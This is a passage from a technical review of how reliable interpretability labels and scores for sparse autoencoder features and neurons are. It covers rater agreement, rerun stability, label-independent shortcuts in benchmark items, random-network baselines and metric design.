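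Two researchers with experience of SAEs checked the agent's descriptions of 40 features. Neither saw the other's answers or the system's own scores. They rated on a five-point scale how plausible the explanation of the connection was, and a rating of 4 or 5 counted as a pass. They also chose one of three relations between the activating text and the promoted words:

- *Equivalent*: both express the same concept.
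- *Shift*: the concepts differ, but the evidence supports a link between them.
- *Break*: the evidence doesn't establish a link.

| Judgement | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility, 1 to 5 | 92.5% within one point | 0.841 (quadratic weights) |
| Plausibility, pass or fail | 92.5% | 0.826 |
| Relation, one of three | 70.0% | 0.576 |

Agreement on pass or fail is high, and a lopsided sample doesn't explain it. The two figures imply that each annotator gave the more common answer for roughly 27 or 28 of the 40 features, so both answers came up often enough to test the annotators' agreement. The kappa is still imprecise because there are only 40 features. A rough 95% interval runs from 0.64 to nearly 1.

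Liu and colleagues deliberately included features with low, middle and high scores from their system. This probably gave a higher kappa than a random sample of the agent's output would have, since most explanations in that output passed the system's tests.

The annotators also judged whether a finished explanation was plausible, rather than finding the pattern themselves, and a fluent explanation may have led both to the same answer. So the study measures agreement on whether a proposed explanation fits, which is weak evidence of whether two people would have written the same label. Both annotators also rated how well the description of the activating text fitted, the judgement closest to ordinary label checking, but Liu and colleagues don't report agreement on it.

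### Why the relation was harder to agree on

Part of the difference in the table comes from the quadratic weights, which penalize a one-point gap only lightly. But the pass-or-fail and relation kappas are both unweighted, and the pass-or-fail kappa is still much higher. The annotators disagreed about passing for three features and about the relation for 12.

The relation is a finer judgement because it depends on how broad a concept is. Liu and colleagues sorted a larger set of features with a language model and then reviewed the results. In their examples, a feature that is active on construction materials and promotes "mortar" and "limestone" is Equivalent, since both sides are about masonry materials, while a feature that is active on legal citations and promotes "statutes" and "enacted" is a Shift. A careful reader could easily call the legal feature Equivalent, because both sides are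 about legislation, or call the masonry feature a Shift from materials in general to masonry in particular, and still find both explanations plausible. More expertise wouldn't settle these equivocal cases unless somebody first decided how broad "the same concept" should be.

The published figures contain a further clue. If the two annotators had used each category the same number of times as each other, chance agreement would be at least a third, and kappa could be at most

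(0.70 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.55

The reported 0.576 is higher than that, so the annotators must have used the categories at different rates. With 40 features, only one kind of pattern gives this value. One annotator chose the same category in all 12 disagreements, and the other chose the same alternative in 11 of them. The first annotator used that category 19 or 20 times in total, and the second used it only seven or eight times.

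This looks like the work of two people who drew one boundary in different places and applied it consistently, rather than of careless raters. The paper doesn't give the counts for each category, so we can't tell which boundary it was, but judging by the examples, it may well have been the one between Equivalent and Shift. If so, a sharper definition and a few worked examples might remove most of the disagreement. The difference between the raters also makes the kappa of 0.576 slightly too high, because Cohen's formula expects less agreement by chance when two raters use the categories at different rates. With pooled rates, as in Fleiss' kappa, it would be about 0.55.

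The agreement between two experienced SAE researchers doesn't show how much people in general would differ. The two have probably learned what a good explanation looks like from the same papers and many of the same features. They might agree more than two linguists would, or than an SAE researcher and a lawyer would about the legal feature. We also can't estimate from one pair how much agreement varies between pairs.

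Other papers from 2026 use more people or more raters but don't fill this gap. *C²R* (2026), which proposes a new way to train SAEs, had three annotators recruited at a university predict where 30 features would be active. Each made 450 predictions, and they matched a model judge's answers 97.3% of the time. The paper doesn't compare the annotators with one another. If they all saw the same windows, though, two people who each differ from the model on 2.7% of the answers can differ from each other on at most 5.4%. Agreement that high would be impressive if active and inactive windows were equally common, but much less so if nearly all were inactive. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) had two raters score 75 features blind, but both were language models.

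### When raters share the same evidence

If two people independently interpret a set of windows the same way, the interpretation doesn't depend on one person's imagination. This matters because a researcher working alone can become convinced of almost any pattern. But people who see the same windows also miss the same things, as did the ten explainers who saw only windows about money.

The stored examples for a feature can omit many of the tokens that activate it. Neuronpedia stores 45 examples for one feature in the paper by Liu and colleagues, and most contain the English word "the". The agent tested each token in the model's vocabulary by itself and found 22 that activated the feature, none of which appeared in the 45 examples. They included the Italian words "nei" and "nella", which combine "in" with "the", and the agent also found related forms in other languages. Two people who read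 only the stored examples could easily agree on a label about the word "the", with a kappa near 1 over many windows, without learning that the feature also activates on Italian words.

Raters can also make the same mistake about evidence they have all seen. Marks and colleagues noticed that their annotators often labelled features by topic, such as "text about politics", and overlooked grammatical patterns, such as "plural nouns". If most annotators share that habit, they will agree on the features they have misread. Marks and colleagues suspect that the instructions caused the habit and suggest testing other versions.

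To find out whether a label is right, researchers have to test a prediction that competing labels would get wrong. Kissane and colleagues did this for a feature that promotes the word "board". The broader of two possible labels was that the feature is active whenever the next word is "board". The narrower one was that it is active when "board" should come next because the same pair of words appeared earlier in the text. They wrote a sentence about a student running her fingernails down a chalkboard. The model confidently predicted "board" after "chalk", but the feature stayed inactive. When they changed the sentence so that "chalkboard" had already appeared in it, the feature became active. This result is evidence against the broader label, even if a hundred people had agreed on it.

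### The estimate that 90% of neurons have one main job

In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had given up on individual neurons too early. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped start the OpenAI project that labelled GPT-2's neurons. The essay's best-known figures come from "preliminary audits" of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, in which roughly 90% of *neuron poles* had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activity, so a neuron that can be strongly positive or strongly negative has two poles, each of which can have a different job.

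This is a labelling result, because a person or a tool had to look at what activates each pole and decide whether it was one thing. A note to the estimate explains how the number changes with the method, but it doesn't identify the judges or give a figure for their agreement. It mentions a tool that assessed the context of each activation, so at least some of the work was automatic.

The note also describes how people corrected the tool. A neuron for the *Titanic* seemed to have unrelated jobs as well, but closer inspection showed that it was often anticipating the word "boat", which the tool missed because it looked only at earlier text. According to Cammarata, such apparent extra jobs nearly always have an explanation of this kind. That may be true, but if people re-examine only the poles that the tool marked as having unrelated jobs, their corrections can only raise the share of tidy neurons.

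Cammarata acknowledges that the number is imprecise. It depends on how much of a neuron's weak activity is considered and on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around Trump, which one rater might call a single job with offshoots and another might count as three jobs. Cammarata included the number mainly because early readers felt lost without a rough figure.

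*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives an even better example, a neuron that is active both in a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. A rater who looks at the text that activates the neuron would say it has two unrelated functions, while one who looks at its effect on the output would say it has a single function, adding "John". Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contribute two unrelated concepts *at once* in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. That doesn't confirm the 90% figure, since a neuron can do one thing at a time and still do different things on different occasions.

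Comparisons with older figures have a similar problem. Cammarata compares the 90% with the median score of 0 out of 14 that Jermyn gave to neurons in 2023, and with the 1.7% of neurons that the OpenAI project found interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata credits better tools and modern models for the improvement. But the models, the evidence shown to raters, the rubrics and the raters all changed together, and nobody can tell how much each contributed unless the same raters score old and new neurons blind under one rubric.

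The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), doesn't report the missing agreement figure. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues studied a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and had AI agents write the descriptions and a model judge test them. They accept that whether a neuron has one meaning can depend on what counts as a single concept, and they prefer to group a neuron's activity by its function in the network. A critical reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), measured how many neurons a model needs on each token, which is unrelated to how people would label them.

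It would take little work for two independent auditors to check the 90% figure. Because most poles have only one job, the useful measure would be how often the auditors agree on the poles with more than one. A random sample of 100 would include only about ten of those.

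## Experiments that repeat the automated labelling of the same features

People who label a feature twice tend to remember their first answer, but a language model has no memory of earlier runs. Researchers can therefore rerun an automated procedure on the same features with one part changed and measure how much the label scores differ.

Two studies from 2026 repeated the automated labelling of the same features. Van der Ben and colleagues found that a feature's score can change completely when the explainer and judge get different windows. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that the average label score of an SAE hardly changes. These results are compatible because noise in single scores largely cancels out in an average. Finding out where the noise in the first study comes from takes more work.

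### Changing one part of the procedure at a time

Van der Ben and colleagues took features from SAEs for two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model about fifty times larger. They aimed for about 250 features in each experiment. Google's Gemini Flash both wrote and judged the labels.

Three of their four tests were simulation, detection and fuzzing. The fourth, *purity*, starts from the label and checks the feature against it. The judge rates how well each window fits the label from 0 to 2, and the program discards the 1s. It then ranks the remaining windows by the feature's activity. For each window that fits, it calculates the share of fitting windows from the top of the ranking through that window. Purity is the average of these shares. If the fitting windows are first, second and fourth in the ranking, purity is (1 + 1 + 0.75)/3, or about 0.92.

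The table gives the ICC for two of the tests, first on Pythia and then on Apertus.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Wording: three paraphrases of each label, judged on the same windows | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 |
| Explainer: Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini, given the same ten windows | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 |
| Corpus: the Pile (mixed text), C4 (web pages), Wikipedia or GitHub code | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 |
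| Draw: five random selections of ten windows from the 100 strongest, with a new label each time | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 |

Rewording a label makes little difference to either test. Gemini Flash judged paraphrases it had written itself, but the ICCs were still 0.80 and 0.87 when GPT-4o-mini wrote the paraphrases for Pythia. Purity behaved much like simulation, with an ICC below zero across draws. Fuzzing scores changed even when a label was reworded (ICCs of 0.24 and 0.27), but they averaged only 0.51 to 0.57, where guessing gives 0.5, so they contained little information that could have been stable.

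Researchers often use label scores to choose features for closer study, so van der Ben and colleagues also compared the highest-scoring features from one run with those from another. They used the *Jaccard index*, which divides the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one. Two top tens that share four features have an index of 4/16, or 0.25. To calculate the *lift*, they divided the index by its approximate value for random lists, k/(2N − k), where *k* is the length of each list and *N* is the number of features. With 250 features and lists of ten, the random value is about 0.02, so an index of 0.25 gives a lift of about 12.

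On Pythia, the detection lift was 42.9 after rewording, which corresponds to nine shared features out of ten, and 2.1 after a new draw, which corresponds to less than one. Detection scores move in steps of 0.05, so many features tie, and which ones make the top ten is partly arbitrary. Simulation scores rarely tie, but their lift after a new draw was still only 0.8, slightly worse than choosing the features at random.

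### Why a new draw changed the scores

In the paper's clearest example, feature 2208 in the Pythia SAE, all five draws produced a label about equations and algebra, and three of the printed labels are identical. The detection score was 0.65 every time, but the simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73, 0.50, −0.01 and −0.18. Since the label hardly changed, van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the noise comes from the test windows.

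The averages that they publish point to a further cause.

| Mean simulation score | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 | Draw 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.08 | −0.12 |
| Apertus | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.09 | −0.13 |

If the program had picked windows independently for each feature, an average over the 239 Pythia features would vary by only about 0.02 from draw to draw. The two models have different features, yet their averages rise and fall together, so something about each draw must have raised or lowered nearly all the scores at once. One guess is that the program used the same random seed (a number that fixes a program's random choices) for every feature. Each draw would then have taken windows from the same places in every feature's ranking, or shown them in the same order. Feature 2208 mostly follows the shared shift, since its score is within 0.1 of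 the draw's average in four of its five draws.

The shift also affects the ICC, because ICC(1,1), the version for random draws, counts a shared shift as noise. The ICC without the shift can be estimated from the published means and standard deviations. For simulation, it rises from −0.02 to about 0.12 on Pythia and from −0.05 to about 0.04 on Apertus. The shift therefore made the scores look somewhat less reliable than they were, but their reliability is poor even without it. The overlap between top tens supports the same conclusion, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the ranking.

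Much of the remaining noise probably comes from having too few test windows. Detection used ten active and ten inactive windows, so changing one answer moves the score by 0.05. Within a draw, the scores of different features averaged 0.6, with a standard deviation of about 0.05. If the judge's answers on separate windows were independent, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of at least 0.06. Twenty windows were too few to tell these features apart, even if they really differed.

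The simulation scores may have had the same problem. The paper defines simulation as a correlation over tokens, but under its printed prompt the judge gives only one number per text. If the program used that prompt, each score is a correlation over a few windows. The simulation scores within a draw had standard deviations of 0.21 to 0.35, close to the 0.23 to 0.33 expected for correlations between unrelated numbers over 10 to 20 windows.

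The text samples were also small. Each corpus contributed 10,000 windows of 32 tokens, and in the corpus experiment only 143 of 258 Pythia features were active in at least ten windows from the Pile. For the other 115, the pool of the "100 strongest" windows must have either contained far fewer than 100 windows or included some in which the feature was inactive.

A low ICC can also mean that the features in the sample truly differ little, as the results for detection on Apertus suggest. The ICC there is 0.41 across corpora but only 0.07 across draws, even though a new corpus also means new windows and so should change the scores at least as much as a new draw. The likely reason is that the features' detection scores were more spread out in the corpus experiment, with a standard deviation of about 0.14 on both the Pile and C4.

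The high ICCs for rewording overstate how reliable the scores are, because the test windows stay the same. A feature that happened to get easy windows gets them every time, so its advantage counts as a stable difference between features. An ICC of 0.86 shows that the judge's scores depend more on a label's meaning than on its wording, but the scores might still change on other windows.

The draw experiment shows that a label score from one small set of windows is a poor guide to the score from another. Because the label and the windows changed together, it doesn't show how much of the change in score comes from the label. To separate the two effects, somebody would have to test the same label on several new sets of windows.

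### When the corpus changes

A feature that scores well on Wikipedia and badly on computer code may be about something that Wikipedia discusses more often. Van der Ben and colleagues accept this, and one of their examples is a feature that seems to depend on the domain in this way. Its label on the Pile was about species of bacteria in the context of infection, and its label on GitHub code was about computer viruses. Both labels scored well on simulation (0.87 and 0.79). The feature probably responds to viruses and infections in general, and the explainer saw different examples of these in each corpus.

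They argue that domain can't be the whole explanation, since agreement was also poor between the Pile and C4, which both contain general web text. That is a fair point, but switching from the Pile to C4 also changes the set of windows. Noise from small samples would lower the ICC even if the corpora had identical content.

Some labels seem to describe the corpus more than the feature. The paper prints the labels of four features on all four corpora. On GitHub code, three of the four got labels about assembly language, a low-level programming language, but on the Pile the same three had labels about product descriptions, headings and titles. These three features come from two different language models, so they are unlikely to all respond specifically to assembly language. More probably, the explainer was given ten pieces of assembly code each time and described that code. Comparing those pieces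 with windows from the same corpus on which the feature is inactive would reveal the problem, because many of those windows would be assembly code too.

### Repeating the choice of label

A label's score can be unstable even when the label is stable, as with feature 2208. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) examines the stability of the labels themselves, for neurons in the image classifier ResNet-50. It uses two automated methods that pick the best label from a fixed list, so a program can count how often repeated runs pick the same label.

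The program makes 100 new collections of images by drawing at random from the original collection, with repeats allowed, and labels each neuron once on each collection. Of the two labelling methods, NetDissect compares the parts of an image that activate a neuron with regions that people have marked and named, while CLIP-Dissect uses a model trained to match images with text. NetDissect's labels were more consistent across collections and tended to be concrete. CLIP-Dissect gave more varied and abstract labels, such as "fostering", though it sometimes found a concept that NetDissect missed. Yan and colleagues suggest that NetDissect is more consistent because it uses information about where a concept appears in the image.

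They propose reporting a set of labels for each neuron instead of a single winner. The program adds labels, starting with the most frequent, until the set covers at least 95 of the 100 runs. If "dog" won 70 runs, "fur" 20 and "animal" six, the set would contain all three. This seems a good way to present an uncertain label, because the reader can see whether the runs agreed and what the alternatives were.

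Yan and colleagues also offer a less convincing mathematical guarantee that the set contains the right label. It assumes that the right label is on the list and beats every other label by a fixed margin. The proof treats the 100 runs as independent, although they all reuse the same images. If the original collection lacks the images that would reveal a neuron's second function, every resample will lack them too. The formula as printed also can't be correct, because it falls to zero when all 100 runs agree.

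### The procedure compared with the type of SAE

Researchers who design a new type of SAE often use label scores to show that its features are easier to interpret. Van der Ben and colleagues' main claim is that the scores depend more on the procedure than on the type of SAE. To test this, they scored three types of SAE for each language model and fitted a statistical model to the results of all their experiments. The statistical model treats each score as a sum of separate effects, such as those of the feature, the corpus and the draw, and estimates how much each effect varies.

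For simulation on Pythia, the draw accounts for 50% of the variance, the corpus for 38% and the type of SAE for 2%. The type of SAE has its largest share, 15%, in detection on Apertus. These percentages are rough at best. For each test they add up to about 100%, which leaves nothing for differences between features, even though the formula includes those differences in the total. The main text also gives different figures from the appendix, such as 59% for the draw instead of 50%.

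On Pythia, average simulation scores varied more between draws than between types of SAE. The three types had means between 0.60 and 0.76, while the five draws for a single SAE ranged from −0.12 to 0.52. A researcher who tested one SAE on the third draw and another on the fifth could easily judge the wrong one to be better. But the shift between draws was nearly the same for both language models, so testing both SAEs on the same draw would probably remove most of it. The ranking of the three types also changed from test to test. The largest difference between two types on Pythia was 0.44 standard deviations, on simulation, but the same two types were practically equal on fuzzing.

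### Stable averages and unstable features

Chanin audited the tests that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues introduced in *SAEBench* (2025), the standard collection for comparing SAEs. Its label score is a form of detection. According to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), the explainer reads 15 windows of 21 tokens each and writes a label. The judge then reads the label and 14 other windows and lists those in which it predicts the feature is active. Ten of the 14 are random, two are among those where the feature is most active, and two are sampled in a way that favours stronger activity. The feature's score is the share of the 14 that the judge classifies correctly, and the SAE's score is the average over 1,000 features.

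Chanin ran this test five times on one SAE for the language model Gemma 2, with a new seed and a new random choice of 1,000 features each time. The average was 0.839, with a standard deviation of 0.004. When the 1,000 features stayed the same, the average was 0.846 and the standard deviation 0.002. Three other SAEs, two of them for other language models, had standard deviations of 0.002 to 0.004. Chanin calculates that if two SAEs each get a single run, their averages must differ by about 0.016 before a researcher can be 95% confident that the difference isn't noise.

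This stability is what we would expect even if the scores of single features were very noisy. With 14 windows and an 84% chance of a correct answer on each, the standard deviation of one feature's score is

√(0.84 × 0.16 / 14) ≈ 0.10

and the standard deviation of an average over 1,000 features is

0.10 / √1000 ≈ 0.003

which is close to the values that Chanin measured. An error of 0.10 is large on this test. A judge that never listed any window would already score about 0.71, because the ten random windows are nearly all inactive, so the useful part of the scale runs only from there to 1.

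A stable average therefore does not show whether the test can rank features. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.10. If the true scores of the features also have a standard deviation of 0.10, the ICC is 0.5. If theirs is 0.03, the ICC is 0.08. The average over a fixed set of 1,000 features is equally stable in both cases.

The two studies agree on detection. Van der Ben and colleagues measured mean detection scores between 0.61 and 0.63 across draws on Pythia and about 0.60 in every draw on Apertus, while the ICCs were 0.18 and 0.07 respectively. They describe mean scores as stable across most conditions, which is right for detection but wrong for simulation across draws, because averaging over features removes only the errors that differ from feature to feature, not a shift that affects them all.

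Even a steady average may not detect the differences that researchers want to measure. Chanin trained four SAEs that differed in a single setting, three times each. The label score didn't clearly separate the four, because differences between training runs and between stages of training were too large. In a smaller version of the test, it did separate a trained SAE, which scored 0.79, from one with random weights, which scored 0.69. A judge that never listed a window would score about the same as the random SAE.

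Average label scores can also hold steady while the features change. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) retrained a large SAE with another seed, and only 30% of features recurred. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) found that more training data made features more reproducible but had no consistent effect on average label scores.

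### What a reliable score for one feature would cost

By the Spearman-Brown formula, detection needs about 14 draws on Pythia to reach an ICC of 0.75. It needs 40 on Apertus, where the single-draw ICC was only 0.071, but the confidence interval allows anything from 20 to more than 200. The formula gives no number for simulation and purity because their ICCs were below zero. Without the shared shift, simulation would need about 22 draws on Pythia.

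In the draw experiment, each draw took five calls to a language model per feature, one to write the label and one for each of the four tests. If detection were the only test, each draw would take two calls per feature, so 14 draws for 250 features would need 7,000 calls. At the speed reported for the Pythia experiments, about 1,000 calls an hour, that would take seven hours. This is reasonable for a study of 250 features, but a dictionary of a million features would need 28 million calls.

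Another drawback of averaging over draws is that each draw produces a new label, so the average describes how well the procedure tends to label this feature, not how good any one of the 14 labels is. A researcher who wants to publish a single label would do better to write it once and test it on 14 sets of 20 windows, which takes 15 calls instead of 28. If most of the noise comes from the test windows, as van der Ben and colleagues believe, the resulting score should be at least as reliable. For a large dictionary, it would make sense to do this only for the features that a conclusion depends on.

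### The Stability Check and the reporting checklist

Van der Ben and colleagues propose a *Stability Check* that researchers can run before they interpret a difference in label scores. The researcher repeats the evaluation several times, changing one part of the procedure, and calculates the ICC and the lift for the top features. They recommend changing the draw, because this takes the fewest resources and the draw often causes the most instability. The evaluation passes if the ICC is at least 0.5 and the lift is at least 2. Van der Ben and colleagues present a pass as a minimum condition, not as proof that the scores are valid.

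The idea is sound and the ICC threshold is sensible, but the lift threshold is far too low. With 250 features and lists of ten, a lift of 2 means that two runs share fewer than one of their top ten features on average. A researcher who plans to study the top ten would surely want most of them to reappear. Seven shared features correspond to a lift of about 26. The lift also depends on the number of features in the sample, so the number of shared features would be easier to interpret.

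The check uses an ICC but doesn't specify which version, and the simulation scores show that the choice can matter. Researchers should also compare the average scores from each run. If these differ by more than chance would explain for that number of features, as they did here, something in the procedure is affecting all the scores, and it is better to find the cause than to average over more draws. Comparisons between whole SAEs depend on the stability of the average, which could be good enough even if the SAE fails the check on single features.

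The accompanying checklist asks every paper to report five things:

- the name, size and domain of the corpus
- the number of active windows and how the researchers selected them
- the number of draws
- the name and version of the explainer
- at least one measure of stability

The checklist leaves out the judge, which van der Ben and colleagues kept fixed in all their experiments and name as a source of variation they didn't study. It also leaves out the number and type of inactive windows in the test. Researchers could complete the checklist without reporting that their scores are based on 14 windows per feature, ten of them chosen at random.

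## Tests of whether a score depends on the label

A label score can be perfectly repeatable without depending on the label. Chanin points out that an arbitrary function of an SAE's features could pass any test of repeatability. In October 2026, Chen found that a simple rule that uses neither the label nor the text scores higher on Neuronpedia's fuzzing items than the language models that judged them.

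### A rule that ignores the label

Chen took 500 random features from an SAE for GPT-2 and the 1,001 fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia had stored for them. Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 70B was the judge in all but one run. When the judges decided whether the marked tokens fitted the label, their balanced accuracy averaged 0.838. The rule "yes if the centre token has a mark", which doesn't use the label, reached 0.979.

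The cue comes from how the program builds the items. It cuts each active window around the token where the feature is most active, so that token is in the centre (ninth of 17) in 91% of cases. It then marks every token with at least 30% of the window's highest activity, which nearly always includes the centre. An inactive window has no activity to guide the marks, so the program picks positions at random, but it resets its random seed first and therefore picks the same positions in all of a feature's inactive windows. These positions almost never include the centre.

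The number of marks is also a cue. Inactive windows have 3.6 marks on average and active ones have 1.9. This is because the program marks only the stronger tokens in active windows, but counts every active token when it decides how many marks an inactive window should get. A rule based on the number of marks alone reached 0.969.

Removing one cue can leave another. Neuronpedia's newer runs for the model Gemma 2 use longer windows in which the strongest token can appear anywhere, and the centre rule's score falls to 0.552. The rule based on the number of marks still reaches 0.981, against 0.794 for the judges. In *delphi*, the open-source program for detection and fuzzing, every inactive window has a mark at the same position, but only 4% of active windows have one there. Chen also noticed that delphi had shown the explainer 10 of the 50 test windows for each feature. SAEBench's detection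 test has no marks, so such rules can't work there.

Simulation scores have a related weakness, because a judge can raise the pooled correlation by knowing which texts are active, without knowing which words are. OpenAI's published data for GPT-2 neurons list the five texts with the strongest activity first. Predicting activity throughout those five texts and nowhere else gives an average correlation of 0.227 with the true activity, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions. GPT-4 didn't see the texts in this order, so it can't have used the order.

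### Whether the judges used the cue

Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the program's code and had to infer which version had produced them. A wrong guess would change only the positions of the marks in inactive windows. If those positions were random, 3.6 marks among 17 tokens would hit the centre about one time in five. The centre rule would then score 0.880, still above the judges' average, but it would beat them on only 523 of the 1,001 runs. The rule based on the number of marks doesn't depend on their positions.

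The items can contain a shortcut without the judges using it. A judge that always followed the centre mark would have scored about 0.98, and the real judges scored well below that. The most informative items are those where the centre mark points to the wrong answer, but Chen found only 16 of them for each of three judges among the first 50 features. Eleven were active windows with no mark in the centre, and the judges accepted nine or ten of them. The other five were inactive windows with a central mark, and the judges rejected them all. These few items give no sign that the judges followed the centre mark. It is less clear whether they used the number of marks, because their accuracy tended to be higher on features where a rule based on that number also did well. Features that are active on one obvious word might be easy for both the judges and the rule.

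Chen also tested whether the position cue changes which features score highest. The test used simulation on 49 features, with Jev, a commercial model that chooses from a fixed set of answers, as the judge. The average score was 0.478 on Neuronpedia's windows and 0.331 on windows without the cue, but the two feature rankings were similar, with a rank correlation of 0.73. This is only mildly reassuring, because when Chen tried the same statistical test on artificial rankings, it didn't detect a problem until the cue had a weight of 0.6 in the mixture.

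The position cue is a bigger risk for anyone who trains a judge on such data. Chen trained a small model on Neuronpedia's windows to predict where features are active, and it scored 0.526 on new features. The same model trained without labels scored 0.438, so most of the first model's success came from the windows. On windows without the position cue, the model trained with labels scored 0.193.

### Building items that require the label

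Chen removed the position cue by cutting 64-token windows from ordinary web text, so that the strongest token could fall anywhere. Predicting activity at the centre gave a correlation of 0.003 on these windows, compared with 0.732 on Neuronpedia's. Researchers who cut their own windows should include the special token that marks the start of a text when they compute the activity. Chen's values had a median correlation with Neuronpedia's of 0.08 without this token and 0.98 with it.

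For fuzzing, the marks in inactive windows should follow the same distribution as those in active windows. A program could copy them from a randomly chosen active window of the same feature and length. The reason this works is a bound on any rule that uses only the marks:

balanced accuracy ≤ (1 + TV) / 2

The total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference, across all sets of mark patterns, between how often a set occurs in active windows and how often it occurs in inactive ones. The centre mark alone gives a difference of about 0.96, which is why the score is 0.979. Making the two distributions the same would reduce TV to 0 and the expected score to 0.5. Chen derived this remedy but did not build the items. It would remove the cue, but fuzzing would still be unstable across reruns.

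Another control is to give the judge the label of a different feature. On the new windows, Jev scored 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, scored 0.194 and 0.019. A judge that relied on marks would still score high after the shuffle, so both models were clearly using the labels. But shuffling can't show that a label is right, since even an imperfect label for the giving-back feature, such as "refunds of money", would easily outscore an unrelated one, such as "species of bacteria".

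Chen recommends that researchers report, beside every score, the score of the best rule that doesn't use the label. This comparison takes almost no effort, but it covers only the rules that someone thought to try. On the new windows, the best prediction based on a fixed position scored 0.015.

### Random networks and random SAEs

Even when a judge uses the label properly, a high score may be weak evidence of what the network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia language models with random numbers and trained SAEs on the randomized models. Fuzzing scores for the random networks were close to those for the trained ones, especially in the larger models.

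One feature of an untrained network, for example, was active on the word "papers" in texts about sandpaper, essays and vehicle documents. A random network still represents each word consistently, so an SAE can find a direction for "papers", and a label that names the word will predict the feature's activity well. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave each word a new random representation every time it occurred, and scores fell nearly to chance. They ran the tests with software based on delphi, and the marks would have helped their judge on the control too. The drop therefore also suggests that the judge wasn't relying on the marks.

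Heap and colleagues could tell the trained network from the random ones by measuring how widely a feature's activity is spread over different words. The spread increased in later layers of the trained network, while most features in the random networks still responded to single words. Trained features that combined a wide spread with a high label score are better candidates for something learned. A random-network baseline therefore guards against mistaking the structure of text for the results of training. It doesn't detect wrong labels, because a label such as "the word 'papers'" can be correct for a feature in a random network too.

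In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the network intact and instead restricted the SAE, forcing its directions to stay close to random starting values (cosine similarity of at least 0.8). Labels scored 0.87 on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary SAE. The researchers conclude that such scores can't establish that features are meaningful.

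This conclusion is right, but the comparison is weaker than it looks. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its random start can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a learned direction at right angles to that start. The encoder, which decides when each feature is active, was also free to learn, and label scores depend only on when features are active. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the encoder at random values, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7, so label scores do seem to fall when the activity patterns are random.

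### Features with planted or known meanings

If researchers create the features themselves, they can check whether an SAE finds them. Korznikov and colleagues used 3,200 random directions as features, combined about 20 at a time to make artificial activity with 100 dimensions, and trained four types of SAE on it. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four types recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones, even though the SAEs reproduced about 71% of the variance.

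A planted-feature test can expose an SAE that rebuilds the activity well from the wrong parts. But it doesn't test labels, because artificial numbers come with no text for an explainer to read. For this reason, Chanin left label scores out of a similar test.

Human annotations provide partial ground truth for real data. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) matched the features of image models to concepts that people had annotated, then changed specific attributes to check the matches. They found that a larger dictionary can weaken the match. This approach can reveal a feature that merely accompanies a concept, but a feature for something the annotators didn't list will look meaningless.

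Researchers can also use known answers to test the raters. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues chose five neurons with unambiguous labels, such as "lizard", and had nine online workers judge each image. The workers were wrong about 13% of the time. If ten images in 1,000 show lizards, a worker with that error rate will pick out about nine of them and wrongly pick about 129 others, so a correct label for a rare feature can look very bad. The test reveals careless raters, but only on easy concepts, where competent people have little reason to disagree.

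### Metrics that reward broad labels

A poor metric can give a misleading score even when the judge's answers are perfect. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) proposed two tests for this. Both start with a correct label and the list of inputs it fits. The *missing labels test* removes about half of those inputs at random, as if the label were too narrow. The *extra labels test* adds about as many wrong inputs, as if the label were too broad. A sound metric should give a lower score in both cases.

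Suppose the giving-back feature is active in 10 of 1,000 windows. A narrow label fits 5 of those 10, and a broad label fits all 10 plus 10 other windows.

| Metric | Correct label | Narrow label | Broad label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall (share of active windows that fit the label) | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Precision (share of fitting windows that are active) | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.995 | 0.99 |
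| Balanced accuracy | 1 | 0.75 | 0.995 |
| F1 (combines recall and precision) | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Half of the windows that fit the broad label are false positives, but its balanced accuracy hardly changes. The label would score even higher in a typical detection test. If the test has ten active windows and ten random inactive ones, there is a 90% chance that the inactive ones will include none of the label's ten false positives, and the label will then score 1.

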